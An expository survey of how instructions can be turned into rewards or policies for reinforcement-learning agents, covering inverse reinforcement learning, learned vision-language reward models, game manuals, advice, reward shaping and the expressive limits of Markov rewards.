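An agent can learn from examples how to act on an instruction, which gives it an instruction-conditioned policy. Or it can learn the goal of the instruction, which gives it a language-conditioned reward, and then work out how to act by planning or practice. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) argues that rewards transfer better than policies to new environments. In its example, "go to the fruit bowl", a detector that recognises a fruit bowl in the agent's camera image is a valid reward in any house, but the route to the bowl differs from house to house.

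Suppose the corridor robot moves to a flat where the kitchen and the bedroom have swapped places. If it has learned to go left when it hears "kitchen", it will enter the bedroom every time and get no reward. If it has learned that arriving in a room with a sink gives a reward of 1, it can practise in the new flat until it reaches the old value of 0.976. This comparison slightly understates what policies can do, because a robot that can see through the doors could also learn to head for the sink. But it would have to learn this from examples, along with everything else about navigation.

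MacGlashan and colleagues had already translated commands into rewards in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015). *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes this earlier system as a kind of machine translation from English into logical formulas. One such formula is true when a certain block is in a certain room, and it also serves as the reward. Fu and colleagues object that people had to design the possible rewards by hand in great detail. They wanted a neural network that computes the reward directly from images and words.

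### From demonstrations back to rewards

Fu and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward that would explain them. Many rewards explain the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, for instance, every policy is optimal. The method therefore needs an assumption about how demonstrators choose, and the maximum-entropy version assumes that the probability of a run τ grows exponentially with its return r(τ):

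p(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ))

So demonstrators usually do what earns the most, but sometimes make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

Suppose the wheels never slip in the corridor and the owner has said "kitchen". Entering the kitchen is worth θ and entering the bedroom is worth 0. A demonstrator then goes left, to the kitchen, with probability e^θ / (e^θ + 1). If demonstrators went left in nine runs out of ten, the method finds the θ that makes this record most likely. At θ = 0, the formula predicts that they go left half the time, which is too low, so θ should rise. At θ = 1, it predicts 73 per cent. At θ = ln 9, or about 2.2, it predicts 90 per cent, which matches the record, and θ stops changing. The gradient, which determines the direction and size of each adjustment, is 0.9 minus the predicted probability.

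For a network with many weights θ, the gradient has the same form:

∇ log p = Σ [ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)] · ∇r_θ(o(s), a, ℓ), where the sum runs over all states s and actions a

ρ_D(s, a) is how often the demonstrators took action a in state s, and ρ_θ(s, a) is how often the best policy under the current reward would do so. The observation o(s) is what the agent sees in state s. Each adjustment raises the reward where demonstrators go more often than the current policy and lowers it where they go less often.

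A task in this set-up combines a house with a command. The layout of the house determines the dynamics and the command determines the reward, so tasks within a single house are the reward-only case. Across houses, even the general model of Hallak and colleagues doesn't quite fit, because it assumes that tasks share the same states, but each house has its own set of positions. Fu and colleagues handle this by making the reward depend on what the agent sees instead of where it is. They start from a learning objective that identifies each task by a unique context, then replace that context with the command. This lets the learned reward apply to tasks outside the training set.

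Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task, with its command and demonstrations.
2. Compute the best policy under the current reward, and how often it would take each action in each state.
3. Adjust the weights of the reward network along the gradient.

Every adjustment requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem in step 2. To keep this manageable, Fu and colleagues divide each house into a grid and give the program the full map, so that it can calculate the best policy exactly. Computing the reward requires only the command, the current images and the action. In principle, an agent could therefore use the finished reward to learn by trial and error in a house for which it has no map.

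The reward network has one part for words and one for images. A recurrent network reads the command word by word and produces 32 numbers. A convolutional network processes four views, one for each compass direction, and adds the results to get another 32 numbers. The program then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, much as Schaul and colleagues did with states and goals, and a final layer turns the products into a single reward. The images already give the type of object at each point, so the network has to learn only that the word "cup" goes with a particular type, not what a cup looks like.

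### The experiment

The experiment uses 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts with 14 kinds of objects. In about half, the agent has to go somewhere ("go to X"), and in the rest it has to carry something ("move X to Y"). It can step forward, turn left, turn right, or pick up or put down an object, and it has 30 steps to finish. Fu and colleagues trained the network on 1,004 tasks, with ten demonstrations each sampled from the calculated best policy. Another 236 tasks were new combinations of objects and places in the same houses, and the remaining 173 were in houses not used in training.

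All the commands came from a fixed grammar. The experiment therefore tests new combinations of familiar words in new surroundings, but provides little evidence about how the agent handles paraphrases. It doesn't address ambiguity either. One of the houses has two beds, for example, and the agent can't ask which one the command refers to.

For comparison, they trained a policy with nearly the same network to reproduce the best action probabilities in the training houses. They also tried adversarial imitation, which trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's and then uses its output as a reward. Finally, they trained a reward network directly on the true rewards. This would be impossible in practice, but gives an upper bound on what the network could learn. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over three training runs:

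| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the best policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Adversarial imitation, learning by trial and error (AGILE) | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| Adversarial imitation, exact planner | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, exact planner | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Regression on true rewards, exact planner | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

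In new houses, the agent succeeded 36.4 per cent of the time with the learned reward and 8.5 per cent with the cloned policy. The cloned policy was already weak in the training houses, and it kept only about a fifth of its success rate in new ones, while the learned reward kept more than half. The cloned policy never succeeded on carrying tasks in new houses. The learned rewards also did somewhat worse on carrying than on walking, often because they rewarded the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down.

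This supports the claim, but the comparison is uneven because the planner that used the learned reward had a complete map of each new house, while the cloned policy had to navigate by what it saw. The planner probably accounts for much of the difference, since adversarial imitation with the same planner reached 28.3 per cent. The advantage specific to inverse reinforcement learning is about eight points.

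### Without the exact planner

A household robot in a new home has no exact planner, so Fu and colleagues also gave the learned reward to a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error and needs no map. Success in new houses fell from 36.4 per cent with exact planning to 8.0 per cent, slightly below the cloned policy's rate. Success in the training houses was also 8.0 per cent, so unfamiliar surroundings can't explain the drop.

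Part of the trouble is exploration, because an agent that moves at random in a house will hardly ever pick up the right object and take it to the right place within 30 steps. Even the reward network trained on true rewards led to only 9.2 per cent success in new houses with this algorithm. Fu and colleagues therefore added a shaping term, an extra reward for moves that bring the agent closer to success. This raised success to 57.5 per cent with the network trained on true rewards, but only to 14.9 per cent with the reward inferred from demonstrations. The inferred reward must have some defect of its own that did not affect the exact planner.

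Fu and colleagues suggest that the defect is noise. For example, a corridor might have the kitchen 20 steps to the robot's left, with a learned reward of 10 for getting there, while the network mistakenly gives 0.1 for stepping onto the square just to the right. With their discount factor of 0.99 and no slipping, walking to the kitchen is worth about 8.3 and stepping back and forth for 30 steps is worth at most 1.5, so an exact planner goes straight to the kitchen. A robot that moves at random will reach the kitchen only about once in 5,000 episodes, but it will find the 0.1 almost at once and learn to keep returning to that square.

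The experiment shows that a learned reward can express a command correctly in a new house if the agent can plan there with a map, but not that an agent can use the reward without a map, which it would need to do for the method to be practical. The shaping term doesn't solve this problem, because computing it also requires knowing the dynamics. Fu and colleagues expected better exploration methods to help. They also concede that a policy may be preferable when there is no time to train in the new environment or training there would be unsafe.

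### Straight from text to actions

Two years earlier, Misra and colleagues had argued for policies because systems that break instruction following into parts need a representation to connect the parts, a planner, and separate training for each part. They instead trained a single network that takes the instruction, the current and recent camera images, and the previous action, and chooses the next action.

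The network moves blocks on a board, with 81 possible actions at each step and about 15 steps per task. The instructions are much more varied than those in the houses. People wrote nearly 17,000 of them, with an average length of 15 words. During training, the agent earns 1 for stopping at the goal and loses 1 for stopping anywhere else, with extra rewards for approaching the goal and for imitating demonstrations. The reward is computed from the true positions of the blocks, so it doesn't have to be learned from text. After training, the network needs neither the reward nor the positions.

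On test instructions, the moved block ended up 3.78 block widths from its target on average, compared with 4.95 for a network that only imitated demonstrations. Doing nothing would leave the block 6.23 widths away. The agent often came close to the target but then failed to stop. On the development data (a separate set for tuning), it used all 40 permitted steps more than half the time.

Misra and colleagues also tried imitation learning with a perfect planner, so that the network only had to identify the block and its destination. The average error on the development data was 2.78, compared with 3.60 for their own method. They accept that splitting the problem probably works better on this board, but argue that a single network avoids assumptions that hold only for one task. The board never changes and the dynamics are always the same, so their result doesn't contradict the experiment in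 the houses.

The average error was 3.49 for instructions with no unknown words, 3.97 for those with one, and 4.19 for those with two. New combinations of known words made no noticeable difference to the error.

### Sorting commands into goals and steps

Karamcheti and colleagues argue that the choice between a reward and a sequence of actions depends on the command. A reward suits "take the chair to the green room", which names a goal. A designer could invent a reward for "go three steps south, then two steps west", but would need a new one for every different sequence of steps.

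DRAGGN first identifies the kind of command. One network picks a function, such as "go up" or "agent in room", and another picks its argument, such as "three" or "red". If the function is an action, the robot carries it out the stated number of times. If it is a goal, the system looks up which room is red, turns the result into a reward and passes it to a planner.

This choice matters in the corridor because the robot's wheels sometimes slip. A robot that interprets "go left" as one step left reaches the kitchen with probability 0.8 and otherwise stops in the hall. A robot that interprets it as a request to reach the kitchen tries again after a slip, which gives a value of 0.976. If the owner wanted only one attempt, the second robot has misinterpreted the command.

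Karamcheti and colleagues tested two versions on commands that people had written after watching a simulated robot. The version with entirely separate networks for functions and arguments correctly interpreted 97 per cent of action commands and 85 per cent of goal commands. It also correctly interpreted 97 per cent of new combinations, such as "up four" after training on "up three" and "down four". The version whose networks shared a representation of the sentence interpreted only 20 per cent of new combinations correctly, although it was slightly better with goal commands. These figures measure only interpretation, in the same small world as in training, with six possible goals.

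DRAGGN assumes that every command is purely one kind or the other. Karamcheti and colleagues mention an exception, the command to go to the blue room without passing through the red hallway. The prohibition concerns the route, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express it.

### Learning a reward from other robots' attempts

Nair and colleagues' method, LOReL, learns from recordings of a robot doing more or less anything, paired with descriptions that people write afterwards of what the robot did. It needs no expert demonstrations or map. The reward comes from a classifier that takes the first image, the current image and an instruction, and estimates whether the change between the images carries out the instruction.

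A recording paired with its own description is a positive example. For negative examples, the method pairs recordings with descriptions of other recordings, or swaps the first and last images so that an opening drawer appears to close. Another network learns from the same recordings to predict what the camera will see after a series of actions. The robot uses this network to predict the results of many series of actions, scores the predicted images with the classifier, and carries out the series with the best score. The prediction network replaces the exact map used in the simulated houses.

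In simulation, LOReL succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts across six tasks when given the original commands, and in 46 per cent when volunteers rephrased them creatively ("spin nozzle left" for "turn faucet left"). Without a pretrained language model to represent the sentences, success fell from 40 per cent with the original commands to 21 per cent with the rephrased ones, so much of the tolerance for paraphrase came from the pretraining. On a physical robot, LOReL averaged 66 per cent over five tasks, and 36 per cent without the swapped images.

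LOReL beat a cloned policy by more than 25 percentage points in simulation, but the recordings there came from random movements, which are poor examples to imitate. The robot also stayed at the same table. The result shows that a robot can learn a useful reward from bad behaviour, which is a different advantage from transfer to new houses. The classifier compares only two images, so it can't judge whether the robot followed instructions such as "move in a circle slowly".

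### Vision-language models as reward functions

Since then, researchers have increasingly used vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, to compute rewards. Many of these rewards measure progress instead of success alone. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a success signal at the end doesn't show a robot whether it is making progress or undoing what it has achieved. A similar problem made trial and error fail in the simulated houses.

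*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such rewards are. In the test, 22 models scored 2,831 pairs of a robot video and an instruction from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 points on average, and the worst by 1.61. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2. The strongest general-purpose models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. A much smaller model that Lee and colleagues trained for this task had an average error of 0.67.

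The averages don't show how much the errors varied from one collection of videos to another. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 points on one collection and by 1.37 on another. The specially trained model came first overall but was off by 1.39 on videos of two robot arms handling a towel.

Collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, and a model trained only on successes is unlikely to learn to give low scores. Lee and colleagues therefore reverse hindsight replay by keeping the video of a success and replacing its instruction with one that the robot failed to carry out or only partly carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot gets a score of 1 when paired with the instruction "clean the pot". They also cut videos short to get examples of unfinished tasks. Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

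They then used the rewards to train a physical robot arm, starting from a policy that had already learned many tasks from demonstrations. The success rates are from 20 trials per task:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

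The ranking matches the accuracy of the two models in the video test, where Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an average error of 0.91. A learned reward can now improve a physical robot by trial and error, which the reward in the simulated houses could not do for its agent. But the robot started from a policy that already succeeded occasionally, so there was something to reward. Rewards and policies are no longer strict alternatives in such systems, which use the reward to correct the policy's first attempts.

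*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of a similar size with a policy that already followed instructions. Its reward model learns to estimate progress and to judge which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. These comparisons make failed attempts usable for training, because their progress is hard to measure but they are easy to rank below successes. In ranking failures, partial successes and successes, the model scored 0.64, compared with 0.31 when trained on progress alone, on a scale from −1 (a reversed ranking) to 1 (a perfect one). Researchers are still studying how to reward attempts that go wrong and then recover, and *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) offers a benchmark for such rewards.

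With Robometer as the reward, the robot's success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 per cent in at most 45 minutes of training. With the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55 per cent. On a two-stage task, the robot succeeded 70 per cent of the time with Robometer and 20 per cent with RoboReward, which was no improvement.

According to Liang and colleagues, the difference on the first task arose because RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. To prevent this error, they train Robometer to assign zero progress when a video is paired with the instruction for a different task.

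In the corridor, the extreme form of this error would be a reward model that gives 1 for entering either room, whatever the owner said. Under this model, a robot that always goes left would earn 0.976, as much as one that follows the command. The true value of always going left would be 0.488, but further training with this reward would give the robot no incentive to change.

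## Texts that inform or advise and leave the task alone

Every command in the simulated houses set a task, and the houses worked the same way whatever the command. But people also give agents texts that set no task, such as manuals, warnings and hints. The reward-only case does not cover these, because in that case a text can change only the reward.

### A game with a new manual every time

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduces a game called Read to Fight Monsters, in which an agent that doesn't read the manual can win only by luck. The player moves on a small grid with two monsters and two weapons. The goal is a sentence such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest", which names a team but no monster. The manual lists which monsters are on which team and which weapons beat which type of monster. Each game has newly drawn rules and a new manual to match, with the sentences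 in random order.

In one example game, the agent has to:

1. Find out from the manual that goblins belong to the Order of the Forest.
2. See that there is a goblin on the grid, and that it is a fire goblin.
3. Find out from the manual that "fanatical" and "shimmering" weapons beat fire monsters.
4. Pick up the fanatical sword, and leave the arcane hammer.
5. Fight the goblin while avoiding a poison bat from another team.

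The reward is 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and the agent loses if it fights the wrong monster or has the wrong weapon. The agent needs the goal, the manual and the grid together. The grid doesn't show teams or weaknesses, and most of the manual is about monsters and weapons that aren't in the current game.

Zhong and colleagues also designed a network for this game, txt2π. It reads the manual once with the goal in mind, giving more weight to words related to the goal, and again with more weight on words related to what is on the grid. The text then adjusts the network's representation of the grid, and the grid adjusts its representation of the text. They compared it with a convolutional network that receives the text as an additional input, and with FiLM, an earlier design in which text adjusts the representation of the grid but not the other way round. In the simplest version of the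 game, where the monsters stand still, the average win rates in per cent were:

| Network | Training rules | New rules | New rules, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 24 | 25 | 13 |
| FiLM | 49 | 49 | 32 |
| txt2π | 84 | 83 | 66 |

An agent that picks both the weapon and the monster at random wins a quarter of the time, about as often as the convolutional network did. An agent that identifies the right monster but picks a random weapon wins half the time. Zhong and colleagues often saw this second behaviour when they removed parts of txt2π, and FiLM may have behaved the same way. So only the full txt2π used both halves of the manual. It did equally well with new rules, although no combination of monster, team, weapon type and element occurred in both training and testing. Its results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points.

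In the full game, the monsters chase the player, each team has several monsters, and the sentences come from human-written templates. An agent that started training on this version won 23 per cent of games. When training began with the simplest version and added one difficulty at a time, txt2π won 65 per cent of games with the training rules and 55 per cent with new ones, while people win consistently. The manuals are also easier to use than real ones because they are always correct and contain the facts the agent needs.

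### What the manual changes

This game fits the general definition of a contextual Markov decision process, but not the reward-only case. The context is a pair (g, d) of a goal and a set of rules:

M(g, d) = (S, A, P_d, R_g, μ)

The goal g determines the reward, and the rules d determine the dynamics. Zhong and colleagues also tried a version modelled on rock-paper-scissors, in which the goal never changes and the manual explains which of three types beats which. Here the context changes only the dynamics, the opposite of the reward-only case. All of their networks learned to play with rules that were absent from training, and txt2π again did best.

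An agent can relabel its experience with another goal but not with another manual, so a world model for this game needs the rules as an input.

However, the manual only describes the rules, which would be the same if the agent had never read it. One can therefore also model the text as changing the agent's beliefs. Let b(d) be the probability that the agent assigns to the rules d. Before it reads anything, its best prediction averages over all the rules that might apply:

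P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ b(d) · P_d(s′ | s, a), where the sum runs over all possible rules d

A reliable manual moves all the probability to a single d. The two descriptions lead to the same behaviour when the manual is correct, but differ when it is wrong. If the owner of the corridor robot says "kitchen" by mistake, the reward-only case still rewards the robot for going to the kitchen. If she mistakenly says that the floor is slippery, the floor stays dry and only the robot's belief is wrong. An agent that doesn't fully trust a manual can keep some probability on other rules, which it couldn't do if the text determined the dynamics.

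### One tip at a time

Advice changes how the agent searches for a good policy, but not the reward or the dynamics. *Select-to-Act* treats its tips as advice. The agent chooses a tip and keeps it for ten steps before choosing again. Rewards are rare in such tasks, so the method also learns to predict them and uses the predictions as an extra training signal.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Read to Fight Monsters, using each sentence of the manual as a tip. These sentences don't quite match their definition of a tip. "Fanatical weapons beat fire monsters" is a fact about the current game, so an agent that has played thousands of games without the manual still won't know which weapons beat which monsters in the next one. The experiment therefore shows whether reading a manual one sentence at a time helps, but provides little evidence about advice that an agent could do without.

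After a million steps of training, the method won 99 per cent of games with one monster and simple wording. With more varied wording and the sentences in random order, it won 79 per cent, and Reader, an earlier method that learns a model of the game and plans with it, won 63 per cent. With two monsters under the same conditions, the method won 29 per cent and Reader 24 per cent, while a planner with access to the true simulator won 83 per cent. Guessing wins about 25 per cent of these games, so neither method had learned much. One reason could be that the agent needs one sentence to identify the monster and another to choose the weapon, but receives only one at a time.

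Zhong and colleagues reported a better result, 43 per cent with new rules on a grid of the same size, but only after training in stages for about 250 million frames. The newer method may well learn faster, but the two results don't show which method would eventually perform better.

How long the agent keeps a tip also matters. Results were similar when it kept each tip for 5 to 20 steps, but worse when it chose a new one at every step or kept the same one for 40.

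### Hints that disappear after training

A clearer example of advice comes from training language models to solve mathematical problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program rewards those with the correct answer. The model can learn only from solutions it produces, so its solutions need some variety. Choosing words more randomly doesn't help much, because it tends to produce either nonsense or the same solution in different words.

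Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, instead add general advice to the problem. They use the same five instructions for every problem, including working backwards from the answer, looking for symmetry and splitting the problem into independent parts. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, five with one instruction each and three with none. If x is the problem, y the solution and I the instruction, the attempts come from a mixture of policies:

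π(y | x) = Σ p(I) · π(y | x, I), where the sum runs over the instructions, including the empty one

The reward R(y, x) doesn't depend on I. A correct answer earns 1 whether or not the model followed the advice, so the only harm bad advice can do is waste an attempt.

After training, the model has to solve problems without these instructions, so the method also trains it to reproduce its correct solutions when it sees the problem alone. This resembles relabelling, because it reuses an attempt made under one instruction as an example for another prompt. The resulting policy is instruction-blind, meaning that it doesn't use the instructions, even though they helped to produce its training data.

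The gain was small and depended on the model. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters solved 25.6 per cent of test problems, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 24.4 per cent after ordinary training with the same algorithm, a relative improvement of 5 per cent. Over five training runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Without the step that trains the model on problems alone, the gain was half a point and could have been due to chance. When that step also included incorrect solutions, the model did worse than with ordinary training, though this variant had only one run.

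A model of 4 billion parameters solved 34.5 per cent of problems when trained with the method, compared with 36.1 per cent with ordinary training. Dilkes and colleagues explain this by the share of problems that the models could solve at least once in 256 attempts before training. The instructions raised this share from 51 to 54 per cent for the smaller model but lowered it from 63 to 56 per cent for the larger one. Advice can help the search only if it leads to solutions that the agent would otherwise miss, and here researchers can check this before training. The study is narrow, because four of its five benchmarks have only 30 questions each and it does not compare the method with other ways of encouraging exploration.

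### Paying the agent to take advice

Another way to use advice is to give the agent a small bonus whenever it seems to be following the advice. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) tried this in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player climbs ladders, collects keys and jumps over skulls. The game's rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random may take a very long time to find one.

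LEARN starts from recordings of people playing the game. Paid volunteers watched three-second clips and wrote matching instructions, such as "climb down the ladder". A network learned from this data to predict whether an instruction matches a series of actions. Its input is the instruction and the share of time spent on each action, which includes how often the agent went left but not when it did so or what was on the screen.

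An agent that earns a bonus for following advice may come to prefer the bonus to the task. Potential-based shaping prevents this. A potential Φ gives each state a number, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is:

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to:

Σ γᵗ · [γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where the sum runs over the steps t = 0 to T − 1

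The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels out. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. No policy can change where the episode starts, so the bonus shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

For example, the robot in the long corridor of the previous section got stuck because a faulty reward gave it 0.1 each time it stepped onto a certain square. Suppose that this square instead has a potential of 0.1 and all others have 0. With a discount of 0.99, the robot gets 0.099 for stepping onto the square and −0.1 for stepping off it one step later, which is discounted to −0.099. These cancel, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth.

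In LEARN, the potential is the network's estimated probability that the actions so far match the instruction, minus the probability that they don't. Because this depends on past actions as well as the current state, Goyal and colleagues add a count of each action to the state. They prove that optimal policies remain optimal when the bonus is added.

They tested LEARN on 15 tasks, each with a reward of 1 for reaching a certain place. In 500,000 steps of training, agents with the bonus completed their task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 without it, an increase of 69 per cent (the paper gives 60). Agents with the bonus learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and more slowly on one. Two of the three descriptions of that task contained the word "jump", which the network had not learned well, probably because players usually jump while moving left or right and people describe all of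 these moves in the same way.

### Stronger learners gain less

The proof guarantees that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, but not that the agent finds this policy sooner. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) argue that language bonuses looked good because researchers compared them with agents that explored badly. Goyal and colleagues, for example, used PPO, a standard learning algorithm that explores mainly by choosing actions partly at random. Huang and colleagues added a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and trained agents in three rooms of the same game.

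They also simulated language bonuses of different quality by comparing the agent's moves with a list of correct ones. The learning score in the table is higher the earlier and more often an agent wins:

| Training | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | – | 0% |
| PPO, bonus for exact matches | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO with curiosity | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO with curiosity, bonus for exact matches | 0.608 | 100% |
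| PPO with curiosity, smaller bonus for partial matches | 0.183 | 73% |
| PPO with curiosity, partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 17% |
| PPO with curiosity, bonus from a trained network | 0.069 | 17% |

A perfect language bonus made plain PPO perform much better, but curiosity alone worked better still. Once the agent had curiosity, adding a perfect language bonus made no statistically significant difference, and adding a realistic one made it perform much worse. Huang and colleagues attribute this to partial matches. In one room, the agent has to fetch a key and then leave by a door on the left. When the bonus ignored the order of the instructions, the agent kept walking to the locked door, because that earned the bonus for the last instruction. Even correct advice can slow an agent down by steering it away from other solutions. In one case the instructions were to take the ladder, but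 the curious agent found that it could jump off a ledge.

These results make the gains from LEARN look less impressive but don't refute them, because Huang and colleagues tested their own reward network rather than LEARN itself. They also list a range of 0 to 1 for the language bonus. If the agents received it in this form, it could never be negative and cancel an earlier bonus, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping wouldn't apply. In the easiest of the three rooms, agents with a language bonus did learn faster than those with curiosity alone. Huang and colleagues add that advice may be worth its drawbacks where exploring is dangerous.

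### Three sentences for the robot

A text can thus inform any part of a decision process. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2022), in *RLang*, designed a formal language that covers every part. A "Goal" names the states to reach, an "Effect" describes transitions or rewards, a "Policy" recommends actions, and an "ActionRestriction" rules some out. RLang doesn't translate English, so a person has to write these statements, but the statements can be incomplete. Where information is missing, the program returns "unknown" and the agent has to learn it. In a simple crafting game, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues gave an agent a list of subtasks, with conditions for starting and finishing each, and left it to learn how to do most of them. This agent learned to solve the game, while one without the list did not.

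For the corridor robot, "go to the kitchen" would be a Goal. If the owner picks the room at random, it would be worth 0.488 on every trip.

"The floor is slippery" would be an Effect. If the robot can only walk, this text makes no difference, because heading for the kitchen is best on any floor. Suppose the robot can also call a second robot for a sure reward of 0.9, and that the floor is waxed half the time, which lowers a move's probability of success from 0.8 to 0.1. Walking is then worth 0.976 on a normal floor and 0.526 on a waxed one. A robot that doesn't know whether the floor is waxed should call for help at once and get 0.9, since even one attempt at walking before calling lowers the average to 0.896. If the owner always tells it about the floor, it can walk when the floor is normal and call when it is waxed, for an average of 0.938, so her information is worth 0.038 per trip.

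"Try left first" would be a Policy. Suppose the owner always wants the kitchen, but the robot is new and doesn't know which direction earns the reward. If it picks a direction at random and sticks to it, its first trip is worth 0.488. With the advice, that trip is worth 0.976. After a few trips, the robot would go left anyway, so the advice would be worth nothing. If the owner mistakenly said "try right first", the robot would end its first trip in the bedroom with no reward, but it could still go left on the second.

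## Instructions about order, repetition and prohibition

The owner of the corridor robot might also say "go to the kitchen, then the bedroom". This instruction needs the continuing version of the corridor, where the robot can leave a room after entering it. No reward for entering rooms can capture the instruction, though it sounds hardly more complicated than "go to the kitchen".

If the robot starts in the hall, every deterministic policy that depends only on the current room fails. Such a policy sends the robot in the same direction every time it is in the hall. If that direction is left, the robot reaches the kitchen and goes straight back in whenever it comes out, so it never reaches the bedroom. If the direction is right, the robot never reaches the kitchen.

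A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, every such reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. So whatever rewards the owner assigns to rooms and moves, at least one of the failing policies will be optimal. The robot needs memory, and the reward has to depend on what the robot remembers.

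Randomness can partly replace memory. A robot that goes left from the hall 99 per cent of the time enters the kitchen first with probability 0.99 and eventually turns right and reaches the bedroom, so it carries out the instruction with probability 0.99. But it takes 250 steps on average to get from the kitchen to the bedroom, compared with 2.5 for a robot with memory. Also, no Markov reward makes this policy better than every deterministic policy.

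### Which policies a reward can single out

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give an exact condition for when some Markov reward makes a given set of policies optimal and all others worse. There must be a function o that assigns each state s a non-empty set of actions, such that:

π is in the set if and only if, in every state s, π gives positive probability only to actions in o(s).

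Given such a function, the proof assigns a reward of 0 to actions in o(s) and −1 to all others. The best possible return is then 0, and a policy achieves it from every state only if it always chooses actions in o(s). Conversely, all optimal policies for a reward have the same action values, so o(s) can be the set of actions with the highest value in s.

The condition rules out "always go in the same direction". In the corridor, two policies obey this instruction, always going left and always going right. If both are optimal, then left and right are both best actions in every room, so any mixture of the two policies is also optimal. One such mixture goes left from the hall and right from the kitchen, so the robot keeps turning round. Similarly, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as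 good.

A single deterministic policy always meets the condition, since o(s) can contain only the action the policy takes. If a task were only a policy to imitate, Markov rewards could therefore express every task that needs no memory. Skalse and Abate consider this test too weak because agents rarely find the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

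### Three definitions of a task

What a reward can express thus depends on what counts as a task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, compare three definitions:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.
- A partial order on policies. Some might be great, some merely good, and some to be avoided at all costs.
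- A partial order on trajectories, which are records of states and actions of a fixed length. This can express a preference for reaching a goal safely within thirty steps over reaching a halfway point within twenty.

They prove that for each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One example works for all three definitions. An agent passes through two states and can take action a or b in each, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. For trajectories, let r₁ be the reward in the first state and r₂ the discounted reward in the second. The two good trajectories have returns r₁(a) + r₂(b) and r₁(b) + r₂(a), and the two bad ones have returns r₁(a) + r₂(a) and r₁(b) + r₂(b). Both pairs add up to the same total, so the good trajectories can't both have higher returns than the bad ones. Changing the discount or the dynamics doesn't help.

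To estimate how often Markov rewards fail to express a task, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike. It was higher under a looser definition of expressing a set, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

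The share of policy pairs that a Markov reward can express follows from Skalse and Abate's condition. If the agent can end up in any state whatever it does, a reward can single out two policies as optimal only if they differ in exactly one state. When they differ in more, mixtures of them are optimal too. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies. Each can be paired with 80 others, 8 of which differ from it in a single state, so a Markov reward can express one in ten randomly chosen pairs. People don't choose their instructions at random, so this figure is a poor guide to how often a Markov reward can't express a real request.

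A program can check whether any rewards would make a given set of policies beat others. It calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. A policy's value is found by multiplying each of these frequencies by the corresponding reward and adding the results. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard methods either find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. Abel and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time.

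They also show that a task may be expressible by a reward in each of two environments, but not by the same reward in both. "Go left" is an example. In the original corridor, a reward for being in the kitchen produces the right behaviour. In a flat where the two rooms have swapped places, the reward would have to be for being in the bedroom. No single reward that depends only on the room produces the right behaviour in both.

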